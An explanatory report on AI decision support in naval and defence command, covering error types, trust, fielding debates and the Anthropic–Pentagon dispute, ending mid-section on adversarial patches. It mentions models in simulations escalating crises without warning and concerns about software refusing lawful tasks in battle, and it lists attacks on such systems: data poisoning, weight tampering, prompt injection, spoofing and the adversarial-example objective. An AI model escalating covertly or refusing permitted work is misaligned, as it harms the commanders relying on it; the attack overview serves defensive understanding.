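# Cybersecurity and AI risk in defence and naval command: why officers need trustworthy AI

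## How AI enters a command decision at sea and how it can fail

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to classify radar contacts, combine sensor data, propose targets, summarise intelligence and draft staff papers. Most of this software describes a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person, and is usually called an AI decision-support system. That person works within a structure of command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Bad advice can enter that structure because the software makes a mistake on its own or because an enemy has caused the mistake, so the reliability of military AI is partly a matter of cybersecurity.

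*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision-support systems that advise commanders to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now tend to train models to find patterns in large amounts of data. Rule-based software is precise and explainable, and it suits well-defined problems, according to *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. The study finds that learned models such as neural networks cope better when data is incomplete and nobody can write down a clear rule, but their reasoning is much harder to inspect. Warships carry both kinds of system, and people call both "AI". Wood and colleagues object to the shared label because a fair criticism of one system often does not apply to another.

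### A contact closing on a ship

A destroyer in the Persian Gulf during a war might detect an aircraft on radar 60 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 450 knots. The aircraft would arrive in eight minutes. If its transponder broadcasts an airliner's identity, a few people in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, have to work out whether the broadcast is true. The tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, has to decide how to respond.

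In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, starts from that case and divides the path from first detection to final assessment into 28 functions. Issuing the order is the 22nd, so software can shape the 21 functions that come before it. An officer who keeps full authority over the order may still have very little independent knowledge of the basis for it.

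Warships had automatic detection long before anyone spoke of using AI on them. Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in 1983. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar detects targets automatically and can track more than 100. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an account from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, describes machine learning models that now improve the sifting of possible threats from environmental "noise", which helps most with cheap drones that behave unpredictably.

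The next step is tracking. The Command and Decision element, an older part of Aegis, merges reports from several sensors into one track file, a process known as sensor fusion. Learned models then help to pick out the tracks that matter. Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis with the Navy, explains the method in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026). Specialists download data from a ship's missions, analyse it ashore and send back new "weights", the numbers that determine how a learned model responds to its input. The company says this takes hours, where the manual process took weeks. This is a manufacturer's description of its own product, and it gives no error rates.

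Identification is where the watch team in the Gulf needs the most help. Iris, software from Rebellion Defense that sits on top of a ship's existing systems, could provide some. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) describes plans to test prototypes on two warships in 2026. Iris compares what a contact claims to be with how it behaves. A small, very slow aircraft that broadcasts an airliner's identity deserves a second look, and so does a supposed oil tanker moving faster than any oil tanker ever has. This check is useful because it catches lies that a busy operator would miss. It would help the destroyer's crew less, because their contact is flying at a normal speed for an airliner.

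Older automation identifies tracks by fixed rules, which can mislead a crew as badly as a learned model can. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper describe an incident on an aircraft carrier training off Virginia. The system labelled each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. A junior watchstander who did not know this reported a dangerous aerial threat, and the tactical action officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. Dorton and Harper call the software AI, but the behaviour they describe is a fixed setting, and a sensible one if the crew knows about it.

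After identifying contacts, the team ranks the threats. Aegis operators do this partly in advance, by defining the conditions that trigger an alert and marking zones where the ship must hold fire unless a contact is clearly hostile. Prediction software can also help. Brent Sadler, a naval specialist at the Heritage Foundation, told Defense One that it could reduce 200 fishing boats to the few worth a patrol's attention. A mistake in peacetime wastes a patrol, but in wartime the same ranking informs the choice of targets, and Sadler stressed that the crew must then also be sure it has the right one.

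The next step is the recommendation. In the process Watermolen describes, the operator picks the weapon, and Aegis calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters. Newer tools take on some of the operator's work. Iris also assigns weapons to targets, and Lockheed Martin credits the learning software in Aegis with identifying the best defensive weapon.

A person normally gives the order to fire, but Aegis and Phalanx, a gun for last-ditch defence, have long been exceptions. Under defined conditions, both can select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger on each shot, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The human decision then comes earlier, when someone chooses the conditions and switches the mode on. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs such weapons. The passages reproduced by Scharre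 (2023), of the think tank CNAS, require an interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning it on and off. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### The headquarters behind the ship

Many of the decisions that bring a ship near a contact start away from the ship, in places such as a maritime operations centre. This is the headquarters from which a fleet commander directs forces across a region, usually from ashore. The US Navy has ten of these centres and wants them all certified by 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Targets Full Certification of Fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026). The article reports that Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who oversees the centres' training and equipment, told a conference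 that AI could help to anticipate an enemy's moves, suggest options and match weapons to targets. GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual* reports that a new manual for the centres will introduce AI. However, Vernazza sounded more tentative about operational planning at the same conference, saying only that there was "probably some AI to be done there".

In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026), Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, the Navy's director of warfighting integration, listed three uses of AI already in use: making sense of large volumes of data, generating possible courses of action, and rapid automated exchanges between machines. The exchanges between machines probably deserve the most scrutiny, since a wrong entry can pass through several systems before anyone reads it.

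Much of the intelligence work runs on the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-supported targeting and intelligence platform, built by Palantir. It processes imagery and video from uncrewed aircraft, among other sources. Station HYPO's *4 Information Warfare Updates From Navy Vice Adm. Karl Thomas* (2025) reports more than 17,000 users across every combatant command and fleet. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters structure that runs the alliance's operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

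In 2026, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed a seven-page strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, which DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) summarises. The strategy calls for an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. One of the council's tasks is to approve in advance how the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment will change in wartime. There is a good case for settling these changes before a war, but they could leave a crew using software under looser rules than those it trained with.

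In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, BryerJoyner named reducing hallucinations, the engineers' term for invented outputs, as a top priority for the Navy. BryerJoyner added that commanders will always take part in the decision and that staff must understand how the software reaches its recommendations.

An episode from the war with Iran in the spring of 2026 shows how much that position requires of a staff. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN that a false report had circulated across the US military, saying a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the sequence of events given by CNN's four anonymous sources.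 An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and drew a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. One source said the affair "almost started a war".

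The evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Still, the mechanism is plausible and rather ordinary, and it involved no attack. Using AI for formatting may have done as much harm as the false conclusion, because a commander treats a finished intelligence report very differently from a tentative chatbot note, and the formatting turned one into the other without adding any evidence. A human check caught the error, but only after the aircraft had taken off. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also described comparable earlier errors and said there was no joint standard for catching them.

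### Three reasons for a wrong output

The Chinese ship was a case of ordinary error. The software was working in the conditions it was built for and nobody interfered with it, but its answer was still wrong. All software makes such errors at some rate, including rule-based software. For example, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported continuing concerns in fiscal 2024 about the software stability and hardware reliability of the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar (*Aegis Modernization Program*).

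A low error rate can also mislead. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one contact in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 contacts, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. An officer who knows these numbers can still use the alarm as a reason to look again.

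Measured error rates stop being reliable under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions it meets in use. Lockheed Martin describes a naval example without using the term. The new drones and cruise missiles that Aegis crews face do not behave like ballistic missiles, which is why there is a hurry to update the weights. In the invented example, suppose that unfamiliar waters and traffic raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. Only about one alarm in fifty would then be real, though the display might look the same.

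Deliberate manipulation is worse than ordinary error in one respect, because the enemy chooses where the error falls. Suppose a classifier detects 99 of 100 hostile contacts and an attacker makes it miss one more boat. Its detection rate drops only to 98%, a change that would barely show in a test of average performance, but that boat may be the one carrying explosives. A good average record is therefore fair evidence about ordinary error but weak evidence about how the classifier will perform under attack.

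An officer who sees only a wrong label usually cannot tell what caused it, and each cause needs a different remedy. Ordinary error calls for a second source, distribution shift calls for fresh data and new testing, and manipulation calls for an investigation and perhaps for switching the system off.

### Where an enemy can reach the system

An enemy who wants to cause a wrong output has six places to work on.

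- The scene itself: camouflage, a decoy or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern designed to make an image-recognition model miss or mislabel an object, changes what an honest sensor records.
- The signals: by spoofing, an enemy sends a false position or identity that a receiver accepts as real, for instance over AIS, the automatic identification system by which ships broadcast who and where they are.
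- The training data: in data poisoning, someone plants false or crafted examples in the material from which a model learns.
- The model: anyone who obtains the file of weights can study it for blind spots, and anyone who can write to the file can change the model's behaviour.
- The text a model reads: in prompt injection, an enemy hides instructions in a document or message, and a language model follows them as if they came from its user.
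- The network: an intruder can steal, alter or cut off the data on which everything else depends, and an Iran-linked actor had already used the AI model Claude to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems before its developer, Anthropic, disrupted the activity, as Schuler reports.

Some of these attacks need no access to a military computer, because a painted deck or a false AIS broadcast is part of the data that the system is designed to collect.

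### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves to be relied on for a given task under given conditions, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. Dorton and Harper borrow a definition from experimental psychology, in which trust is the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Some philosophers object that one cannot trust a machine, since it has no goodwill to betray. Balis and O'Neill avoid this objection by requiring only positive expectations about how the system will behave, whatever one thinks about its motives.

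Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship trusted a report that did not deserve it. The opposite happened in the carrier incident off Virginia, though there the officer was relying on people rather than a machine. After the false alarm, the watch section needed nearly half a deployment of correct calls before the tactical action officer trusted it again. During those months the officer did not trust a section that was trustworthy, and might have hesitated to act on a real warning.

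Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains how people's trust in a system can fail to match its quality. People form trust partly on rational grounds, such as a system's record, and partly on feeling and social norms. Only the rational grounds relate to how good the system is, so a familiar format or a colleague's enthusiasm can raise trust without any improvement in the system. The thesis looks for ways to weaken an adversary's forces by undermining their trust in their own AI. An enemy might therefore not need to break a system if a few embarrassing failures or a rumour can persuade officers to stop using it.

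Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, as the junior watchstander did in passing on the label of an impossible threat. It also means missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when an operator ignores a fast boat on the horizon because the display shows nothing. Language models may make this worse. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

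Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when it is correct. In the worst case, an officer who has seen two false missile alarms in a week dismisses a third that is real.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is. Dorton and Harper give an example from their interviews with people who had worked in naval intelligence. A collector of signals intelligence had learned that one tool was good at pointing out signals a human might miss but poor at identifying them, so the collector used it to find signals and classified them by other means. Dorton and Harper gathered nine stories about gaining or losing trust. In eight of them, including all five about losing trust, the change depended on whether the user could understand what the software was doing. Nine stories are too few to support a general law, but they suggest that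 users can accept a tool that is sometimes wrong if they know when and why, and that officers need this knowledge more than general advice to trust AI more or less.

### What a ship adds

Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, writes from the point of view of an executive officer, a ship's second in command, and starts with connectivity. Bandwidth at sea is scarce and intermittent even in peacetime. In a war the enemy will try to jam it, and the ship may choose not to transmit, because doing so gives its position away. Babick concludes that AI on board must run on the ship's own hardware, with no outside dependencies. BryerJoyner told GovCIO Media that the Navy is pursuing a mixed approach for its operations centres, which would use the cloud but have enough computing and storage on site to keep working when the link is lost.

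Running AI on a ship's own hardware also has drawbacks. Lockheed Martin still analyses Aegis mission data ashore because the work takes significant processing and a ship has limited computing power. The company is developing a kit to do the analysis on board. Until such a kit is in service, a destroyer that has gone silent presumably cannot send its data ashore or receive updated model weights. Its models therefore become outdated when the enemy is most likely to try something new. The crew also loses its easiest way to check a doubtful output, which is to ask someone elsewhere who has other sensors or a different model.

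Watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, according to Babick, who wants sailors to trust the software enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. To judge a recommendation, they need to see the pattern behind it and the model's confidence in it. But a sailor near the end of a watch, with an aircraft eight minutes away, has little time or attention for reading an explanation.

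## Three views on how far commanders should rely on AI

People who agree about how military AI works still disagree about how far commanders should rely on it. Some want it in service quickly because they expect delay to do more harm than the AI's errors. Others would rely on a system only after it has performed well in hard conditions. A third group thinks certain decisions, above all those on lethal force and nuclear weapons, should not depend on AI however well it performs in tests. Many officers combine these views. An officer can consistently want a chatbot for supply paperwork tomorrow and years of trials for any system that labels a contact hostile.

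### Field it quickly

The case for speed is that faster machines can give people more time to think. In the Gulf example, a destroyer's crew has eight minutes to deal with an unknown aircraft. If identification takes six, the captain has two left to send warnings, wait for a reply and decide. Software that cuts identification to two minutes would leave the captain six. This gain depends on the enemy not having used the same technology to shorten the eight minutes.

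Acting Navy Secretary Cao makes a similar promise for the whole fleet, saying in the U.S. Navy's announcement of its AI strategy that the plan "enables faster, better decisions". The Navy intends to pick out its most promising AI projects, evaluate them quickly and expand the ones that work.

The whole Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has also made speed its policy. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the opening lines, the Department of War (2026) predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and orders to open up data and expand computing power. One of the projects, GenAI.mil, offers generative AI models to the department's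 three million personnel.

Hegseth also changed the rules. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a Barrier Removal Board is to meet monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. Some of the department's testing rules are policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive them. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a table of the tasks from the software reseller Carahsoft, lists a target of deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO Media quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on the reasoning: "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

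Advocates of speed also compare the software with the people who do the work now, who make serious mistakes. The Navy's own investigation of the *Vincennes* disaster found that operators in the combat information centre reported the Iranian Airbus descending, when the ship's recorded data correctly showed it climbing. A tool that only showed the captain the correct altitude trend might have helped. On this argument, holding back a tool until it is nearly perfect means accepting the current rate of human error in the meantime.

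The remaining argument is that systems improve through use. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers used the software, technology companies changed it, and the soldiers tried it again. Developers working only in a laboratory would probably have taken longer to learn what a targeting staff needs.

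The best-known figure in this debate comes from the same CSET report, which found that about twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand. That cell handled time-critical targeting in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, CSET described the cell as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history" and found that the corps had matched its performance. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance repeats the figure of 20 soldiers instead of 2,000 and specifies that the corps reached comparable efficiency during exercises.

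The comparison is between a staff in an exercise and a staff in a real war, and it measures efficiency, roughly how much targeting work a given number of people can get through. It does not measure accuracy, so a staff of twenty could match the pace of two thousand and still choose worse targets, or better ones. The two cases are also about twenty years apart, and networks and digital maps improved a great deal in that time, so the hundredfold reduction cannot all be due to AI. Even a tenth of that saving would matter to a fleet headquarters that is short of trained people.

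CSET also reports a more ambitious goal of having soldiers and software together help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but a commander who personally approved every decision would have only 3.6 seconds for each.

The war with Iran has since provided a larger example. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a court filing that became public in June 2026 that Maven, running a government version of the Grok language model, had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. This is good evidence that the platform can keep up with a war, and supporters of quick adoption can fairly point out that no amount of further testing would have shown this.

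### Prove it first

Babick, a retired naval officer, thinks the Pentagon's talk of decision advantage is "largely irrelevant" to the executive officer of a destroyer. That officer wants to know whether the software will work when the satellite link drops, and whether the crew can still fight without it. In a July 2026 article, Babick turns these worries into demands for any AI that comes aboard by 2027.

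Babick recommends modest uses of AI. Software should search maintenance logs to find recurring faults before they spread, for example from a gas turbine to the reduction gears and lubricating oil. It should condense deck logs and engineering reports so that an executive officer can connect a combat system's faults with irregularities in the power supply without reading two hundred pages. It should also help junior officers prepare for their qualification boards, and bring up the right instructions immediately when a compartment is flooding.

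Each of these uses has conditions. A maintenance tool has to learn from the ship's own history, because fleet averages may not describe it. A summary has to let readers get back to the source so they can check what it left out. The emergency tool may draw only on verified technical documents under version control. Otherwise, Babick argues, a model might compose a plausible procedure from its general training data when a sailor has the least time to question it.

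Babick also fears that sailors will lose the ability to work without the software. Satellite navigation eroded the fleet's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation, and the Navy is still trying to recover it. Babick wants ships to perform better with the software but still be able to fight without it. An executive officer should therefore ask three things before accepting any AI tool: what manual process remains if it fails, whether the watch has trained to work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or it has moved into the tool.

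Even a good local model will sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. Babick's example is a case of distribution shift, in which a maintenance model trained on peacetime steaming gives dangerous advice in combat, when the crew drives the engines far harder. Babick wants watchstanders to routinely ask which data led to a recommendation, how certain it is and what the analysis excluded. The commanding officer who accepts the advice remains fully responsible for the result.

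The resulting standard requires software to work offline with no loss of performance, let users trace its reasoning, leave the ship's networks stable, and measurably reduce the crew's workload. The software must also fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice before the gap becomes a hazard".

Babick works for EdgeRunner, a company that develops AI to run without a network connection, so the demand for offline operation suits the employer's business. The demand is still sound, because warships often lose their link or choose to stop transmitting. The demand to fail loudly is much harder to meet. A crashed program is easy to notice, but a model that has misread a contact may display the wrong label in the same colour and with the same confidence as a right one. Babick also writes about an enemy who cuts the ship's communications, but the list has no separate requirement for dealing with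 an enemy who feeds the software false data. Red teaming, in which people attack a system as an enemy would, could be that requirement, and some acquisition specialists want it to be part of operational testing.

A separate CSET report on decision-support systems at the headquarters level distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Engineers can check a prediction of where a missile will be in twenty seconds against thousands of past flights. For predicting what an enemy admiral will do next, there is no accurate model and little direct data, and CSET concludes that some of this uncertainty will never go away. A commander might reasonably rely on software for the intercept but treat its forecast of the admiral's actions as one more opinion. CSET also proposes training, qualifying and regularly certifying the units that use such systems.

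Specialists in intelligence have come to similar conclusions. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that the greatest risk is the lack of a way to judge models before they reach the field. The title refers to the film of *The Hunt for Red October*, in which a Soviet submarine captain switches off his torpedoes' safety features and one of them sinks his own boat. The article proposes judging each model for a specific purpose, because an invented detail that is a nuisance in an office can kill people in a theatre of operations.

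Without agreed standards, officers have to improvise. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an imagined commander who had to devise a procedure for AI-assisted targeting on the spot. The procedure turned out to be sound, but only by luck, and the next commander may be less lucky. Australia's Defence AI Policy, adopted in March 2026, requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. The article supports the policy, but the doctrine commanders need to apply it is still under review.

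The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models conflicts with the need for users to learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses through experience. The signals collector whom Dorton and Harper interviewed had learned this way what one tool did well and badly. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, that knowledge goes out of date, and a ship's crew might never learn when to doubt the software.

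Insisting on proof also has drawbacks. CSET notes that combat data is scarce, which limits what any system can learn. The same scarcity should limit what any test can establish. If a system's performance in war can only be proven in war, a navy that waits for complete proof will enter the war without the system. Babick's standard avoids much of this problem by starting with maintenance and paperwork, where sailors can check the results every day. It is much less useful for deciding when to trust a classifier that has never been exposed to a real attack.

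### Keep some decisions out of its reach

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, argues in its 2019 position paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* that the law places its obligations on human beings. A commander must judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and someone must be able to answer for that judgement afterwards. Software cannot be held responsible, however low its error rate. The Red Cross does not object to AI in headquarters as such, and accepts that faster analysis could help commanders to spare civilians.

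Other critics argue that AI lacks abilities that command requires. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, argues that ethical judgement in command requires a theory of mind, the ability to grasp what other people perceive, intend and suffer, and that current AI does not have one. The paper also doubts whether a future system could apply ethical principles consistently under stress or enemy interference, and asks how anyone would verify that it did. The claim about current systems is open to dispute because language models do well on many written tests of theory of mind, although those tests are very different from a crisis with an armed opponent.

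A false alarm in 1983 illustrates the kind of judgement these critics have in mind. A Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a malfunction, partly because he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five. That expectation came from his reasoning about what the Americans would do, not from the satellite data, and he might have been wrong.

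The demand for a firm limit on AI has the widest support when it comes to nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

These promises leave room for AI to influence the decisions people make. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services. AI is central to interpreting the incoming data, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. An AI-written summary could therefore influence a nuclear decision even though a person makes it, much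 as software shapes the 21 functions that come before an order to fire on a ship.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also explain why a treaty would be difficult. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable way to find out what a neural network will do, or whether a headquarters uses one. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding limits, and that states could begin by being more open with each other about their research.

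So far, governments have mostly issued declarations. The United States launched one in February 2023 that places military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross have jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, though such a treaty would do little about the advice officers receive. Support even for voluntary declarations may be weakening. About 60 states endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

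The most difficult objection to a fixed limit concerns the victims of human error. If tests showed that a system mistook civilians for fighters half as often as experienced officers did, keeping it away from decisions on lethal force would lead to more deaths, and the families would take little comfort from knowing that a person had made the mistake. Someone who accepts the Red Cross's argument can reply that the commander may consult the system but must still make a real judgement. That reply depends on whether a tired officer can make such a judgement in 72 seconds.

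### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement over limits of this kind reached the courts. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are largely undisputed. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited uses including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

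In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, under a heading that put "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its services. It is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger to national security with compelling its services as essential. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

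Anthropic's position on weapons was closer to Babick's than to the Red Cross's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A more reliable model could, in principle, remove that objection. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, but the company argued too that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, a problem that a better model would not fix. Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and mass surveillance did not stop officers from using Claude for advice.

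The government was worried about who controls a tool once an operation is under way. Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change its models, and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make the software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a public post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues on practical grounds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Commanders have good reason to care about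 that, because software that refuses a lawful task during a battle is as useless as software that has crashed.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access its models once they are inside a national security system, and that the limits on use exist only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

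On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found a risk because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

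The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

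Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. The removal was planned for the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, and the Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Babick's question about what remains when the software fails also applies to a headquarters that loses its supplier.

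Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough for a given military task. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern would also apply to the models that replaced Claude. The affair also suggests that a supplier's contract is a weak way to limit military AI, because the customer can switch to a supplier that doesn't impose the limit. People who want lasting limits would need to write them into law or into the armed forces' own orders.

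### The facts on which the views part

Evidence cannot settle all of this disagreement. If the law requires a person's judgement before an attack, that requirement applies however low the AI's error rate is. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts that people can investigate.

One question is how easily an enemy can deceive or corrupt these systems. Maven's results in exercises are encouraging if such attacks are rare and difficult, but much less so if a printed pattern or a false AIS broadcast is enough to deceive the system, because an enemy would then have good reason to use one in a real conflict.

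Another question is whether officers catch the software's errors, since every side in this debate relies on them to do so. Hegseth's supporters can accept imperfect software because a person gives the order, Babick calls the human in the loop "the real safeguard", and the nuclear declarations also depend on that person. If officers usually approve what the screen displays, human review provides less protection than each side assumes.

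The record of the war with Iran should also influence people's views. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an impressive pace, but the same war included the strike on a school in Minab, and anyone judging the war fairly has to establish what part AI played in either.

Language models give advice on matters where there may be no correct answer to check it against. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which models acting as national leaders escalated crises, sometimes without warning. Whether a staff should ask such a model for courses of action depends on whether newer models behave better and on how officers use the advice.

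The value of proving a system before relying on it depends on how well trials ashore predict its performance in battle. If they predict it well, a navy can reasonably wait for the results and will then know what to expect. If they predict it poorly, passing them is weak grounds for trust, and a commander has to choose between using a system whose wartime behaviour nobody knows and leaving it switched off.

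## Deceiving the sensors: disguise, adversarial patches and false signals

Among the attacks that need no access to a ship's computers, researchers have paid most attention to patterns computed to mislead image classifiers. But these patterns have so far worked less well against ships than plain disguise has.

### How a small change flips an answer

An image classifier gives each label it knows a score and reports the label with the highest one. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model is, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

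$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

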